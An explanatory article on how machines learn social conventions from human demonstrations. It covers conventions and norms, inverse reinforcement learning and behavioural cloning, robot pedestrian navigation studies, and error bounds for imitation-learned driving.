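# Learning social conventions from demonstration, and whether what is learned carries over to new situations

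## Social conventions and the ways machines learn from demonstrations

A social convention is a pattern of behaviour that people in a group follow because the others do, even though a different pattern would have worked about as well. Driving on the right is the standard example, and greetings, table settings and languages are others. Learning from demonstration is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns from records of what people did, instead of from a goal that a programmer has written down. Machines that have to act among people, such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and programs that play team games with human partners, can pick up local conventions this way. It is harder to test whether what they learned also holds in the next building, or in a country with other habits.

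Two people walk towards each other in an office corridor two metres wide. Each moves a little to their own right, and they pass.

### Conventions and norms

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis set out to explain how language could rest on convention when nobody had ever met to agree on the words. He based his answer on coordination problems, in which several people must each choose an action, the outcome depends on all their choices, and more than one combination would suit everyone. His examples include drivers on a winding two-lane road and two people whose telephone call has dropped, one of whom should call back while the other waits. In each case, people choose based on what they expect the others to choose.

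The corridor belongs on his list. Score 1 for a smooth pass and 0 for a bump, with the first walker's score given first:

| | Second walker steps to own right | Second walker steps to own left |
|---|---|---|
| **First walker steps to own right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First walker steps to own left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two of the four combinations work. Each of the two is an equilibrium, meaning that neither walker gains by changing sides alone.

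Lewis's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives in full, has five clauses. In the corridor example, stepping right is a convention if (1) everyone steps right, (2) everyone expects everyone else to step right, (3) everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations, (4) everyone prefers that all step right, provided that at least all but one do, and (5) everyone would equally have preferred that all step left, had at least all but one been stepping left. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fourth clause makes the pattern stable and the fifth makes it arbitrary. Lewis later settled on a looser version that tolerates exceptions.

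*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this account as still arguably the received view in philosophy, though critics have disputed nearly every part of it. Tyler Burge's objection is the most relevant to a machine that learns by watching. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, because they could, with comparable effort, have learned a different one that served the same purpose. If he is right, people can follow a convention without knowing that it is one. For example, office workers who have never seen anyone pass on the left may think that passing on the right is simply how people walk.

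A social norm adds the expectation that people ought to follow it. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book on social norms, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri counts a rule as a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain type of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation), and they believe that enough others expect them to follow it, perhaps with punishment if they don't (a normative expectation).

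The empirical expectation that others will follow a convention is enough for a person to follow it too. Someone who wants to get down the corridor has good reason to step to the same side as others. Norms tend to require something a person would rather not do, such as sharing or waiting, so knowing that everyone else complies can make cheating more tempting. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) describes conventions as growing out of harmonious interests, and norms out of an open or potential conflict between the individual and the group.

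The boundary between conventions and norms is not fixed. On Bicchieri's account, someone who greets strangers the wrong way is mostly the only one who loses out, but a reckless driver injures other people, so they blame the driver and the traffic convention becomes a norm. Lewis thought that conventions generally tend to become norms, because people who break them act against what others expect and prefer. Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency is not an essential feature of conventions, because people could keep to a convention in Lewis's sense without thinking that anybody ought to. Bumping into someone in a corridor inconveniences both people, so passing on the right probably falls somewhere between greetings and traffic rules.

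A learner cannot observe either kind of expectation in a record of behaviour. Bicchieri contrasts norms with brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does and would keep doing if the neighbours stopped. To tell such a habit from a convention, a learner has to know what people would do if others behaved differently, and a recording of people behaving as usual does not show that. Prohibitions are even harder to learn this way. One of Bicchieri's examples is the rule against staring at someone you pass. Hours of footage from a busy corridor could contain no staring whether the people in it were obeying the rule or had no interest in one another.

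Asking people what they think one should do is of limited help in learning social conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reviews studies in which people's own beliefs about what one should do matched their conduct poorly. Their beliefs about what *others* thought they should do were often a better guide to how they behaved.

### What the corridor leaves open

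Even a robot with complete knowledge of the physical task, including the walls, walking speeds, shoulder widths and the harm a collision would cause, could not work out which side to pass on. In a mirror image of the scene, all of those quantities stay the same, but each successful pass on the right becomes a successful pass on the left. A perfect planner would therefore find two equally good solutions and have no basis for choosing between them.

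Real corridors are seldom so symmetrical. A door that opens into one side might make the other side a better choice, and some philosophers, including Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, therefore treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a solution was to arise and last. But to the extent that neither side is better, the side people keep to depends on the history of their particular group, and the learner has to find it out from their behaviour or from somebody who knows.

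Practice in simulation does not teach a program which convention a society follows either. In self-play, a program trains by interacting with copies of itself and adjusts its behaviour towards whatever scores well. Two simulated walkers that lose points for collisions will soon stop colliding. They may settle on keeping right or keeping left, depending on chance events early in training, and will score perfectly with each other either way. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) gives the example of self-driving cars that learn to avoid one another in a virtual world, then drive on the wrong side of the road in the society they enter.

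### Three ways to learn from the walkers

So the machine needs demonstrations. Suppose a camera has filmed a few hundred encounters in the two-metre corridor, all between colleagues who work on that floor.

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward. Arora and Doshi (2018) define it formally in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A *state* is the situation at one moment, which in a corridor means where each walker is, how fast each is moving and how far away the walls are. An *action* is what a walker does next, such as stepping right, stepping left, slowing down or carrying straight on. A *policy* gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state. A *reward function* assigns a score to states or actions, such as a point for each metre of progress and a heavy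 penalty for a bump, and a walker who maximises reward maximises the total over time. A demonstration is a record of the states a person was in and the actions they took.

The model's *transition function* gives the state that follows each action. In the corridor, that state depends largely on what the other person does. If the machine models one walker at a time, the other walker's habit of stepping right is part of the transition function, just as the friction of the floor is.

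**Copying the action.** Behavioural cloning treats the footage as a set of questions with known answers. Each state is a question, the action that the person took is the answer, and the program adjusts its policy until it predicts the answers well. It needs no account of why anyone stepped right. That makes the method cheap and easy to apply, and it also means that the policy has firm support only in states like those on film. (A copied policy can also drift, since each small error may carry it into a state that no demonstrator was ever in.)

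Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what the walkers value by searching for a reward function under which the filmed behaviour would have been a sensible choice. The designer typically picks features, which are measured properties of a situation such as progress towards the far end, distance to the nearest person and distance to the right-hand wall, and defines the reward as a weighted sum of them. The program sets initial weights, computes how someone with that reward would walk, compares the result with the footage, adjusts the weights and repeats.

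Arora and Doshi take their argument for the extra work of learning a reward function from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, but what people want usually stays the same, so a machine with the reward function can work out new behaviour for the new conditions. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the program has found the right reward, and Arora and Doshi also explain that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

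In the corridor, two different rewards can produce the same walk among colleagues who always step right. A *clearance reward* values progress and distance from other people, while a *wall reward* values progress and closeness to the right-hand wall. With the clearance reward, the machine steps right because the other person is about to do so and that leaves the most room. With the wall reward, it steps right because being near the right-hand wall is itself rewarded. The convention is therefore part of the transition function in the first model and part of the reward in the second. If everyone filmed in that corridor steps right, no amount of footage will show which model is correct.

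**Inferring the rule.** A program can also search for an explicit rule that the walkers seem to follow. It starts with a list of candidate rules, drops those that people often broke, and gives most credit to those that people went out of their way to follow, for instance by taking a longer path. A glare or a muttered apology after someone steps left is also evidence of a rule, and the program could not get this evidence from the steps alone.

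Bicchieri defines a norm as a rule *for* a type of situation *in* a population, so such a program has to learn more than "step right." It also has to work out whether the rule covers all corridors or just narrow ones, and all people or just those on this floor. The action itself can be described in several ways. "Step to your own right" and "step to whichever side the other person leaves free" match the same movements in every clip. Lewis noticed something similar in the telephone example, where the two people do different things (one rings, one waits) or the same thing (each follows the rule that the original caller rings back), depending on how one describes it.

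### Four changes to the scene

On film the three methods may be impossible to tell apart. They separate when the scene changes.

In transfer to a *new layout*, the people, the task and the convention stay the same, and only the physical arrangement changes. An example is a move to a corridor four metres wide. In the old corridor, "shift half a metre to the right" and "walk half a metre from the right-hand wall" produced the same path, so a cloned policy could have learned either. In the new one, a policy that learned the wall version makes the walker cross the corridor unnecessarily. IRL with the clearance reward predicts a shift just large enough for comfort, and none if the two people are already on separate lines. IRL with the wall reward predicts the same detour as the cloned wall version. The inferred rule gives the correct side but leaves open how far to move.

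In transfer to a *new person or group*, the convention holds but the individuals differ in pace, patience or skill. An example is a stranger who is late and walks down the original corridor at twice the usual speed. A policy cloned from unhurried colleagues will probably start stepping aside at the same distance they did, which is now too late. A machine with the clearance reward can recalculate and step aside earlier if it has a fair estimate of how the stranger moves. But the same reward is wrong for *predicting* the stranger, because it encodes how the colleagues traded time against space, and the stranger trades them differently. The rule "keep right" still gives the correct side, but it doesn't cover timing or any courtesy owed to people in a rush.

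In the next situation, the corridor ends in a narrow doorway with five people waiting to go through. The cloned policy was trained only on demonstrations of walking around people ahead, so it may well step to the right and walk past the line to the front. The clearance reward does no better, because it favors the quickest route that touches nobody, which could mean slipping into a gap near the door. The rule "keep right" doesn't cover taking turns either.

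All three methods fail here because the footage contained no situation that required waiting. The doorway is also a different kind of social problem. Each person would gain by going first, so the queue looks more like a norm in Bicchieri's sense than a coordination problem in Lewis's. The economist Robert Sugden has argued that patterns of the form "whoever is already in possession keeps it" can count as conventions even though each person would like the others to give way. Lewis's definition excludes such patterns. Whether the queue is called a norm or a convention, handling it correctly is transfer to a *new task*.

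Finally, suppose the machine moves to a country where people pass on the left. A cloned policy, a machine with the wall reward, and a machine that has inferred "step to your own right" all step right, into the path of the oncoming person. A machine with the clearance reward can adapt, but only if it replaces its old model of how other people move. Once it expects them to step left, stepping left leaves the most room. The rule "step to whichever side the other person leaves free" also still works, provided the machine can see early enough which side that is. This is transfer to a *new convention*, which differs from transfer to a new group because the action that used to be correct is now wrong.

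A method cannot fairly be expected to predict the left-hand convention from the original footage, which contains no information about it. A machine can reasonably be expected to adjust after some evidence from the new place, but the test result means little unless the report states how much evidence the machine received. Testing a machine after three filmed encounters is very different from testing it after three thousand, because with enough new footage even plain cloning will succeed by learning the convention again from scratch.

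A machine can succeed at one of these forms of transfer and fail at another. A clone that has learned "shift half a metre to the right" handles the wide corridor but fails abroad. A machine using the clearance reward can handle the wide corridor, the stranger and even the other country, but still jump the queue. A program that always checks which side the locals use would pass the test abroad but might still misjudge a runner. A claim that a method "generalises" should therefore specify the change it generalises to.

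The most common test in machine learning covers very little of this. Researchers train a program on part of the data and measure how well it predicts the rest. Arora and Doshi list this among the ways to check whether an IRL method generalises, and it is a sensible check for their purpose, which is extending to states absent from the demonstrations. It can show that a program has done more than memorise individual clips. But if the held-out clips come from the same camera, they show the same colleagues doing the same thing under the same convention. They may include some unfamiliar positions and distances, which is a mild version of a new layout, but they include no new group, task or convention. If the local convention is to step right, the test cannot distinguish a policy that always steps right from one that steps wherever the locals step.

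## Robots that learn how pedestrians pass one another

One common method for working out what pedestrians value comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which used it to predict which streets taxi drivers in Pittsburgh would take. Other researchers have since applied the same mathematics to people passing one another at a hotel entrance, in an office and in a narrow doorway. The method suits pedestrians because it allows for inconsistency. In the corridor described above everyone stepped right, but a week of real footage might show people passing on the right in 80% of encounters and on the left in 20%. A method that looks for the single best path would have to treat the 20% as mistakes.

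### Maximum entropy IRL, step by step

The method scores whole paths. Each path has a list of feature totals, f, such as the metres walked, the seconds spent close to another person, and a 1 if the walker passed on the right. The path's score, called its reward, is the weighted sum w·f, and the program has to find the weights w.

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed in 2004 that a learner should match the average features of the behaviour it is shown. If filmed pedestrians walk 12 metres on average and pass on the right 80% of the time, the learner's paths should have the same averages. When the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, a learner that matches the averages earns as much reward as the pedestrians do, whatever the weights are. But many different mixtures of paths have the same averages. In one of them, all the paths that pass on the right might follow the same ten-centimetre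 strip of floor, even though matching the averages doesn't require this.

Ziebart and colleagues choose among these mixtures by the principle of maximum entropy, which they take from E. T. Jaynes: use the most spread-out distribution that still matches the averages. Entropy, −Σ P(path) log P(path), measures the spread. To maximise it under the constraints, attach a multiplier to each feature average (together these form w) and one more, λ, to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each path to zero gives

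−log P(path) − 1 + w·f(path) + λ = 0

and therefore

P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible paths. The multipliers have become the reward weights. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

To find w, the program makes the filmed paths as probable as it can. Their average log-probability is w·f̃ − log Z, where f̃ stands for the observed feature averages. The derivative of log Z turns out to be the feature averages that the model itself expects, so

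gradient = observed feature averages − expected feature averages.

If the people on film pass on the right more often than the model predicts, the weight on passing right goes up. If they walk less far than it predicts, the weight on distance goes down. Training stops when the model's predicted averages match those in the film. As long as each action has only one possible outcome, the search can't get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

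The expected averages are the hardest part to compute, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. The program computes them by planning backwards from the destination. It adds up exp(reward) over all the ways onward from each position, and the ratios between these sums give the probability of each action. Then it works forwards from the start to calculate how often a walker following those probabilities would visit each position. Multiplying the visits by the features gives the expected averages. The program then updates the weights w and repeats the planning.

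For the taxi test, Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the rest. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The new trips were in the same city, so this is a weak test of whether the model carries over to a new road layout.

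A model that applied the exponential formula to one action at a time instead of to whole paths came close, at 77.3%. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first street, this model gives the separate route a 50% probability and the other two 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each route a third.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, the formula is only an approximation, and it assumes that this randomness has little effect on behaviour. This simplification matters more for crowds than for taxis, because drivers can almost always predict where a turn will take them, while in a corridor the main source of uncertainty is the other person.

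### An 80% preference for the right

Suppose two paths past an oncoming walker differ only in side, and the feature value is 1 for the right-hand path and 0 for the left-hand path. The model's probability of passing on the right is then exp(w) / (exp(w) + 1), where w is the feature's weight.

Training might start at w = 0, where the model predicts 50%. The footage shows 80%, so the gradient is 0.3 and w rises. At w = 1 the model predicts 73% and the gradient is down to 0.07. The gradient reaches zero when the prediction is 80%, which happens when exp(w) = 4, since 4/(4 + 1) = 80%. This gives w = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

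Now somebody parks a cabinet in the corridor, and the right-hand path becomes 2 metres longer. If each metre costs 0.5, the right-hand path loses 1 unit of reward:

| | Reward for right | Reward for left | Predicted share passing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paths equal** | 1.39 | 0 | 80% |
| **Right-hand path 2 m longer** | 0.39 | 0 | 60% |

Nobody filmed the corridor with the cabinet in it, so the 60% depends on several assumptions.

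The program has to learn the weight on distance (the penalty per metre) from other footage. When both paths are always equally long, the observed and expected distances match whatever that weight is, so the gradient for it is always zero.

In the model, the preference for the right also has the same strength in every corridor and for every person, equivalent to ln 4 / 0.5 ≈ 2.8 metres of walking at these weights. But the original 80% could also come from a building where four people in five always keep right and the fifth always keeps left. A 2-metre detour might change nobody's choice there, in which case the prediction of 60% would be wrong even though the model fitted the footage perfectly.

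The most doubtful assumption is that passing on the right is a preference. On Lewis's account, people step right because they expect the other person to. If both walkers can see the cabinet, they might both switch to the left, or both keep right out of habit, and the share passing right could jump to almost any value. A smooth fall from 80% to 60% would make more sense if people were choosing between two brands of coffee. The percentages also have to describe what the pair does together, because two people who independently chose their own right 80% of the time would pick clashing sides in 32% of encounters (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and at 60% they would clash in 48%.

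### A neural network in place of the weights

A weighted sum cannot express "keep right only where the corridor is narrow" unless the designer adds a feature for it. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaces w·f with a neural network that computes a position's reward from its features, but keeps the same planning step.

The gradient now has two factors. The first is the difference, at each position, between how often the demonstrators went there and how often the model predicted they would. The second is the effect of each network weight on the reward at that position. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, computes this second factor. If people cross a patch of floor more often than predicted, training adjusts the network to give that patch a higher reward. A network with a single linear layer reproduces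 the 2008 method. With convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring squares of a map, the network can also learn spatial features, so researchers don't have to define features such as distance to the wall by hand.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems, with demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. It did about as well as the best existing methods on a standard benchmark and better on one where the reward varied sharply from place to place. Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, later trained a network of this kind on a large open dataset of pedestrian trajectories. The network is more flexible, but the search can now get stuck at a local optimum, and researchers no longer have a short list of weights to inspect for a preference such as "right, 1.39."

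### Early tests, 2014 to 2016

In 2014, Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, in *Transferring human navigation behaviors into a robot local planner*, asked whether a reward learned in one place works in another. They used overhead recordings of two outdoor scenes in Zurich, a sidewalk by a hotel entrance and the area outside a university building. They treated pedestrians who had somebody close by as the experts, 51 in one scene and 28 in the other. They described each moment with three features: the distance to the nearest person, the direction to that person, and the angle at which the two were approaching. They learned the reward with a different nonlinear form of IRL, based on Gaussian processes, and the resulting policy chose a speed and a turning rate.

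They then compared the policy's choices with those of pedestrians whom they had kept out of training. The average errors in walking speed, in metres per second, were:

| | Trained at the hotel | Trained at the university | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested at the hotel** | 0.235 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| **Tested at the university** | 0.254 | 0.297 | 0.250 |

The learned reward seems to transfer between the two scenes without loss. The reward learned at the hotel even appears to work better at the university than the one learned at the university, but the errors vary so much from moment to moment (standard deviations are mostly around 0.2) that the differences mean little. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues say that the two scenes are quite similar and call for more varied tests. In both, the nearest person was usually walking the same way as the expert. Oncoming people were less common, so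 the data contain few examples of two people getting past each other, the behaviour at issue here. Both scenes are also in the same city, presumably with the same conventions.

After each comparison, the test also moved on to the next recorded position of the real pedestrian, not the position the policy had chosen, so small errors could not build up. The learned reward still beat a hand-written cost function based on theories of personal space in every combination of training and test scene. Adding up the values for all the people nearby, instead of using only the nearest person, gave no clear improvement and sometimes made the policy worse.

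In *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kim and Pineau used a learned cost function to drive a robotic wheelchair. An expert first steered the wheelchair on 17 runs of one to three minutes, mostly in an open lab and never in a hallway. A depth camera divided the floor ahead into cells, and twelve yes-or-no features marked each cell as high, medium or low on four measures: crowd density, the speed of the people there, the risk of somebody moving into it, and distance to the goal. Kim and Pineau learned the cost function with Bayesian IRL, applying the exponential formula to each action separately.

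The learned penalties were 1.0 for high density, −1.2 for low density, 1.7 for a cell that people were about to enter and −2.3 for one that they were leaving. A crowded cell whose occupants were moving out therefore had a lower penalty than an empty one that somebody was about to enter. When a pedestrian crossed from the side, the wheelchair steered towards his current position and passed behind him, as the human driver did. A standard planner, the Dynamic Window Approach, steered away from him and into his future path, and often had to stop.

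Next came a busy university hallway, which had played no part in the training. Each controller made the trip ten times, with a person on board who could take over:

| | Human driver | Learned planner | Standard planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closest distance to a pedestrian (m)** | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| **Distance at which avoidance began (m)** | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| **Time to goal (s)** | 41.3 | 49.4 | 45.3 |
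| **Commands given by the person on board** | 100% | 18% | 68% |

This is real evidence of transfer to a new layout and to new people, although the wheelchair still needed help, mostly because the camera could not see behind or beside it. (The standard planner's time is flattering, since a human was driving for most of it.)

None of the twelve features distinguishes left from right. The cost function is similar to the clearance reward from the corridor example. In one of the controlled tests, a pedestrian walked straight at the wheelchair and turned to a random side, and the wheelchair passed on the other. The wheelchair should also work in a country where people pass on the left, provided that the pedestrian moves first. Kim and Pineau noticed that pedestrians often did. If the pedestrian waits for the wheelchair to move, nothing in the cost function breaks the tie between left and right.

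Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), made the side on which people pass part of the model. They also dealt with walkers whose paths clash, by assigning probabilities to joint paths that cover everyone in the encounter, including the robot. The model has two layers. The first gives a probability to each way of passing, such as left or right of a person or a pillar, and the second to the exact curves people might walk once they have settled on a way of passing. Features for the curves include travel time, acceleration, speed, and closeness to people and obstacles. Features for the way of passing include the side, whether somebody cuts through a group, and how well the best available curve scores. There are too many possible curves to sum over, so the program estimates average feature values from random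 samples.

Kretzschmar and colleagues tested their model on two datasets. For the first, motion-capture cameras tracked four people walking around a room for an hour, which gave 81 joint paths. The walkers had newspaper articles to memorise at each stop so that they would not think about their walking. The second dataset contained 71 joint paths from 12 minutes of footage of a hotel entrance. The researchers split each dataset into fifths, trained the model on four and tested it on the remaining one. It predicted positions over the next four seconds more accurately than three alternatives, including the *social force model*, which treats pedestrians as particles attracted to goals and repelled by obstacles.

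As with the taxis, the held-out encounters came from the same place as the training ones. A weight on the side feature can record a local habit of passing on the right, and its sign would be wrong in a country where people pass on the left. In one trial, a robotic wheelchair's model predicted that a pedestrian would go round an obstacle on one side, but he insisted on the other, and the wheelchair, which could replan five times a second, gave way. Replanning didn't change the learned weights, so a robot abroad might start with the wrong prediction for every new person it met.

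### Resembling a person and being comfortable to meet

All three studies score a robot by how closely it behaves like a human. Kim and Pineau define a path as socially adaptive if it resembles the one a person would plan in similar conditions. This is sensible because nobody knows how to write down a formula for socially acceptable movement. But they also suggest, without having asked any pedestrians, that pedestrians probably felt more comfortable with the learned planner.

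The hallway figures show how the two measures could give different results. The learned planner began to avoid people at 1.32 metres and the human driver at 1.06. That difference of 26 centimetres is an error if the planner is judged by how closely it resembles the driver, but only the people in the hallway could have said whether they liked the extra warning or found it odd.

Distance from a recorded path can also rank mistakes in the wrong order. Suppose a person on film passed half a metre to the right of the corridor's centre line. A robot that passes half a metre to the left is a full metre off, even if the other walker adjusts easily. A robot that takes the correct side but passes 30 centimetres closer to the other walker is off by only that much, even though it may have touched her.

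Kretzschmar and colleagues asked ten people to watch animated paths and say whether each came from a human or a program. The judges took 79% of the real human paths for human, 68% of those from the learned model, 40% of those from an earlier version and 35% of those from the social force model. This is a better test than measuring the distance from a recorded path, because a path can look human without matching any particular recording. Still, the judges were watching from above, with nobody coming towards them, and a path can look human even if it passes too close to someone.

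### Doorways and unseen places

In the corridor example, every method failed at the doorway because no demonstration had included waiting. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) included waiting in their demonstrations for *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulator, a robot and a person approach a narrow opening from opposite sides. The network receives an overhead image of the scene, the past paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal, and returns a reward for each square of a 60-by-60 grid. "Stay" is one of the five available actions, and the training data mark where the demonstrator stopped for more than three seconds.

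The researchers had only 15 demonstrations, so they added artificial paths from six random starting points near each real one. These created accidental peaks in the reward map where the robot could get stuck. The researchers smoothed out the peaks by penalising sharp differences between similar neighbouring squares. In five runs of each of 13 new episodes, the robot got through about 92% of the time with the smoothing and about 82% without it. When it instead followed a simple rule of going back to the start and waiting if stuck, it also got through about 82% of the time, but it took some 30 seconds longer, and in two episodes the starting point was in the person's way.

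A program can learn to wait from a few examples of waiting. The transfer is narrow, because the new episodes changed the starting points and goals but kept the same scene. The simulated person also never gives way and always has priority, so letting the human go first is correct every time. The program would face a new situation if a person stopped to let the robot through.

Failed demonstrations might also help when good ones are scarce, though ordinary footage of polite pedestrians contains very few failures. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* reports that a method that learns from both failed and successful attempts generalised better than a standard maximum entropy method, especially when there were few successes.

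Researchers have now tested larger models in places absent from their training data. *SocialNav* (2025) reports such a test in which the model's own moves determined what it met next, unlike the step-by-step comparison in Zurich. It scored 82.5 and 82.9 on two measures of social compliance, compared with 36.1 and 36.6 for a rival model, CityWalker. The full system combines imitation with a later stage of reinforcement learning, but a version trained only by imitating real data also clearly beat three other models trained in the same way on the same data, so the design of the network must account for some of the transfer. The paper's examples of good conduct include keeping to sidewalks, so a high score may depend more on having learned where people walk than on having learned how they pass one another.

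### Pedestrians who cannot react

Testing a robot in a real crowd is slow and could hurt somebody, so researchers often play back recordings of pedestrians and put the robot among them. The recorded people walk exactly as they did originally, whatever the robot does.

Kretzschmar and colleagues compared their method with a conventional planner using recordings of two pedestrians in a hallway moving aside for a third person. They deleted the third person and put each program in that place. Their method was never blocked and kept at least 0.34 metres away from the pedestrians on average. The conventional planner came within 0.16 metres when given a small safety margin, and with a large one it had to stop in 60% of time steps. But the recorded pedestrians had already made room for a human and could not adjust to the program, so the test favoured a program that moved like the missing person.

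Testing a robot against played-back recordings of pedestrians can exaggerate some mistakes and miss others. If the robot steps left while the recorded person is also moving that way, they will collide, although a live person would probably have swerved. If the robot cuts across somebody's path with ten centimetres to spare, the pass counts as clean because the recorded person can't flinch or slow down in response.

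*Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation* (2026) takes a similar approach with simulated crowds. Its pedestrians walk between random points without responding to the robot, and may bump into it if it gets in their way. The paper presents this as a challenging case, which is fair for collision avoidance. One test mixes very slow and very fast walkers into the crowd, which is a useful check on transfer to a new group. But pedestrians who never respond don't coordinate with the robot. In the table of two walkers from the corridor, this means one walker has already chosen a side, and the robot only has to work out which side is free. The robot can learn to follow a convention this way, but not that stepping aside early shows the other person which side to take.

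The most direct comparison of copying with trial and error comes from *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026), which turns ordinary videos into simulated scenes that a robot can move around in. A policy that copied the movements recovered from the videos succeeded in 55.3% of trials on held-out videos. A policy that learned from scratch by trial and error among the people in the scenes succeeded in 91.4%. Copying first and then practising gave 90.0%, so starting from the copied policy didn't improve the success rate. The paper attributes this to practice taking a policy off the recorded path, where it can fail and learn to recover. The robot can still learn something about local habits from the videos, because it practises among the people in them. If those people keep right, a robot that keeps right will collide less.

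The same work also tested replacing the recorded pedestrians with reactive ones. Training with a learned prediction model called Trajectron++ did about as well as playback but ran more slowly. Training with social-force pedestrians did substantially worse, perhaps partly because the held-out test videos are also recordings and could favour a policy trained on recordings. The social-force pedestrians may also react in the wrong way. Kretzschmar and colleagues had found that the social force model simulates crowds well but predicts individuals poorly, particularly when they are trying to avoid each other.

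## Cars that imitate human drivers

Behavioural cloning can train a neural network to steer, accelerate and brake as human drivers do. Dean Pomerleau used it in 1988 for his ALVINN system, and it is still a common starting point for self-driving research. Driving is more demanding for this method than walking down a corridor because trips last longer, mistakes can kill people, and a policy trained in Boston would have to handle the opposite convention in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

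### How small errors add up

Suppose the demonstrators all kept to the middle of their lane, but the cloned policy steers slightly too far to the right and leaves the car half a metre off centre. The recordings contain no example of steering back from there, so the policy's next action is little better than a guess. Another poor action takes the car even further from anything in the recordings.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a limit that Ross and Bagnell proved on how much worse a clone can do than the human expert it imitates. Suppose a trip lasts T steps, with a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step. If the clone would choose a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the *expert* met, its total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

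With T = 50 (five seconds of driving at ten decisions a second) and ε = 0.001, the clone has at most a 5% chance (50 × 0.001) of making a mistake somewhere along the expert's route. In the worst case, the mistake comes at the first step and ruins all 50, so the average number of ruined steps is 5% of 50, or 2.5. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the average is about half that, because later mistakes ruin fewer steps. A mistake at step 40, for example, ruins only the last ten or so.

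Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), supplies the missing examples. First the expert drives, and the program trains a clone on the recording. Then the clone drives, and the program records the situations it gets into, including those half a metre off centre. The expert labels each one with the action she would have taken. The program adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new clone and repeats. In early rounds the expert can share the driving, since a bad clone may get into situations that a better one would never meet.

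With DAgger the limit becomes uTε plus a constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Leaving out the constant, the limits are:

| | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Cloning, T²ε** | 2.5 | 10 |
| **DAgger when mistakes are easy to undo (u = 1)** | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| **DAgger when one mistake ruins the trip (u = T)** | 2.5 | 10 |

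The 0.05 therefore depends on the expert being able to recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. The proof also needs a well-behaved (strongly convex) measure of error, plenty of data in each round, and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. The constant could easily be larger than 0.05, so the theorem is a better guide to how the cost grows than to its size on a given trip. DAgger's ε also differs from the other ε because it is the error of the best available policy on the situations the learners met, which may be harder than those the expert met.

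On a real road, u depends partly on other people. A car that drifts towards the next lane can usually recover if the driver there leaves room, but otherwise it may not. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the video games Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., where crashes harm no one. Using it to learn to drive in traffic would require a simulator or a very alert safety driver, because the learner has to make its own mistakes.

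### When cloning avoids the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can also keep the growth of total error proportional to T, the number of steps, without asking the expert any questions. To do this, the program has to train with *logarithmic loss*. This loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the network gave to the action the driver took, rather than a count of wrong predictions. It is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%. Many cloning systems already train this way.

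Their proof compares whole trips instead of single steps. Until the clone first disagrees with the expert, both would encounter the same situations, so the chance of a disagreement during a trip is the same whichever of them is driving. If the clone would have matched the expert throughout 98% of the expert's trips, it will also match her throughout 98% of its own. On each remaining trip, its shortfall relative to the expert is at most T. With n recorded trips, training with logarithmic loss reduces the chance of a disagreement to roughly log|Π|/n regardless of trip length, where |Π| is the number of policies the program chooses among. The clone's average shortfall is then on the order of T·log|Π|/n.

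This is consistent with the T²ε limit, which starts from an error rate per step. Foster and colleagues start from an error rate per trip and show that this rate need not grow with the length of the trip. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall didn't increase with task length once they scaled the rewards to account for length.

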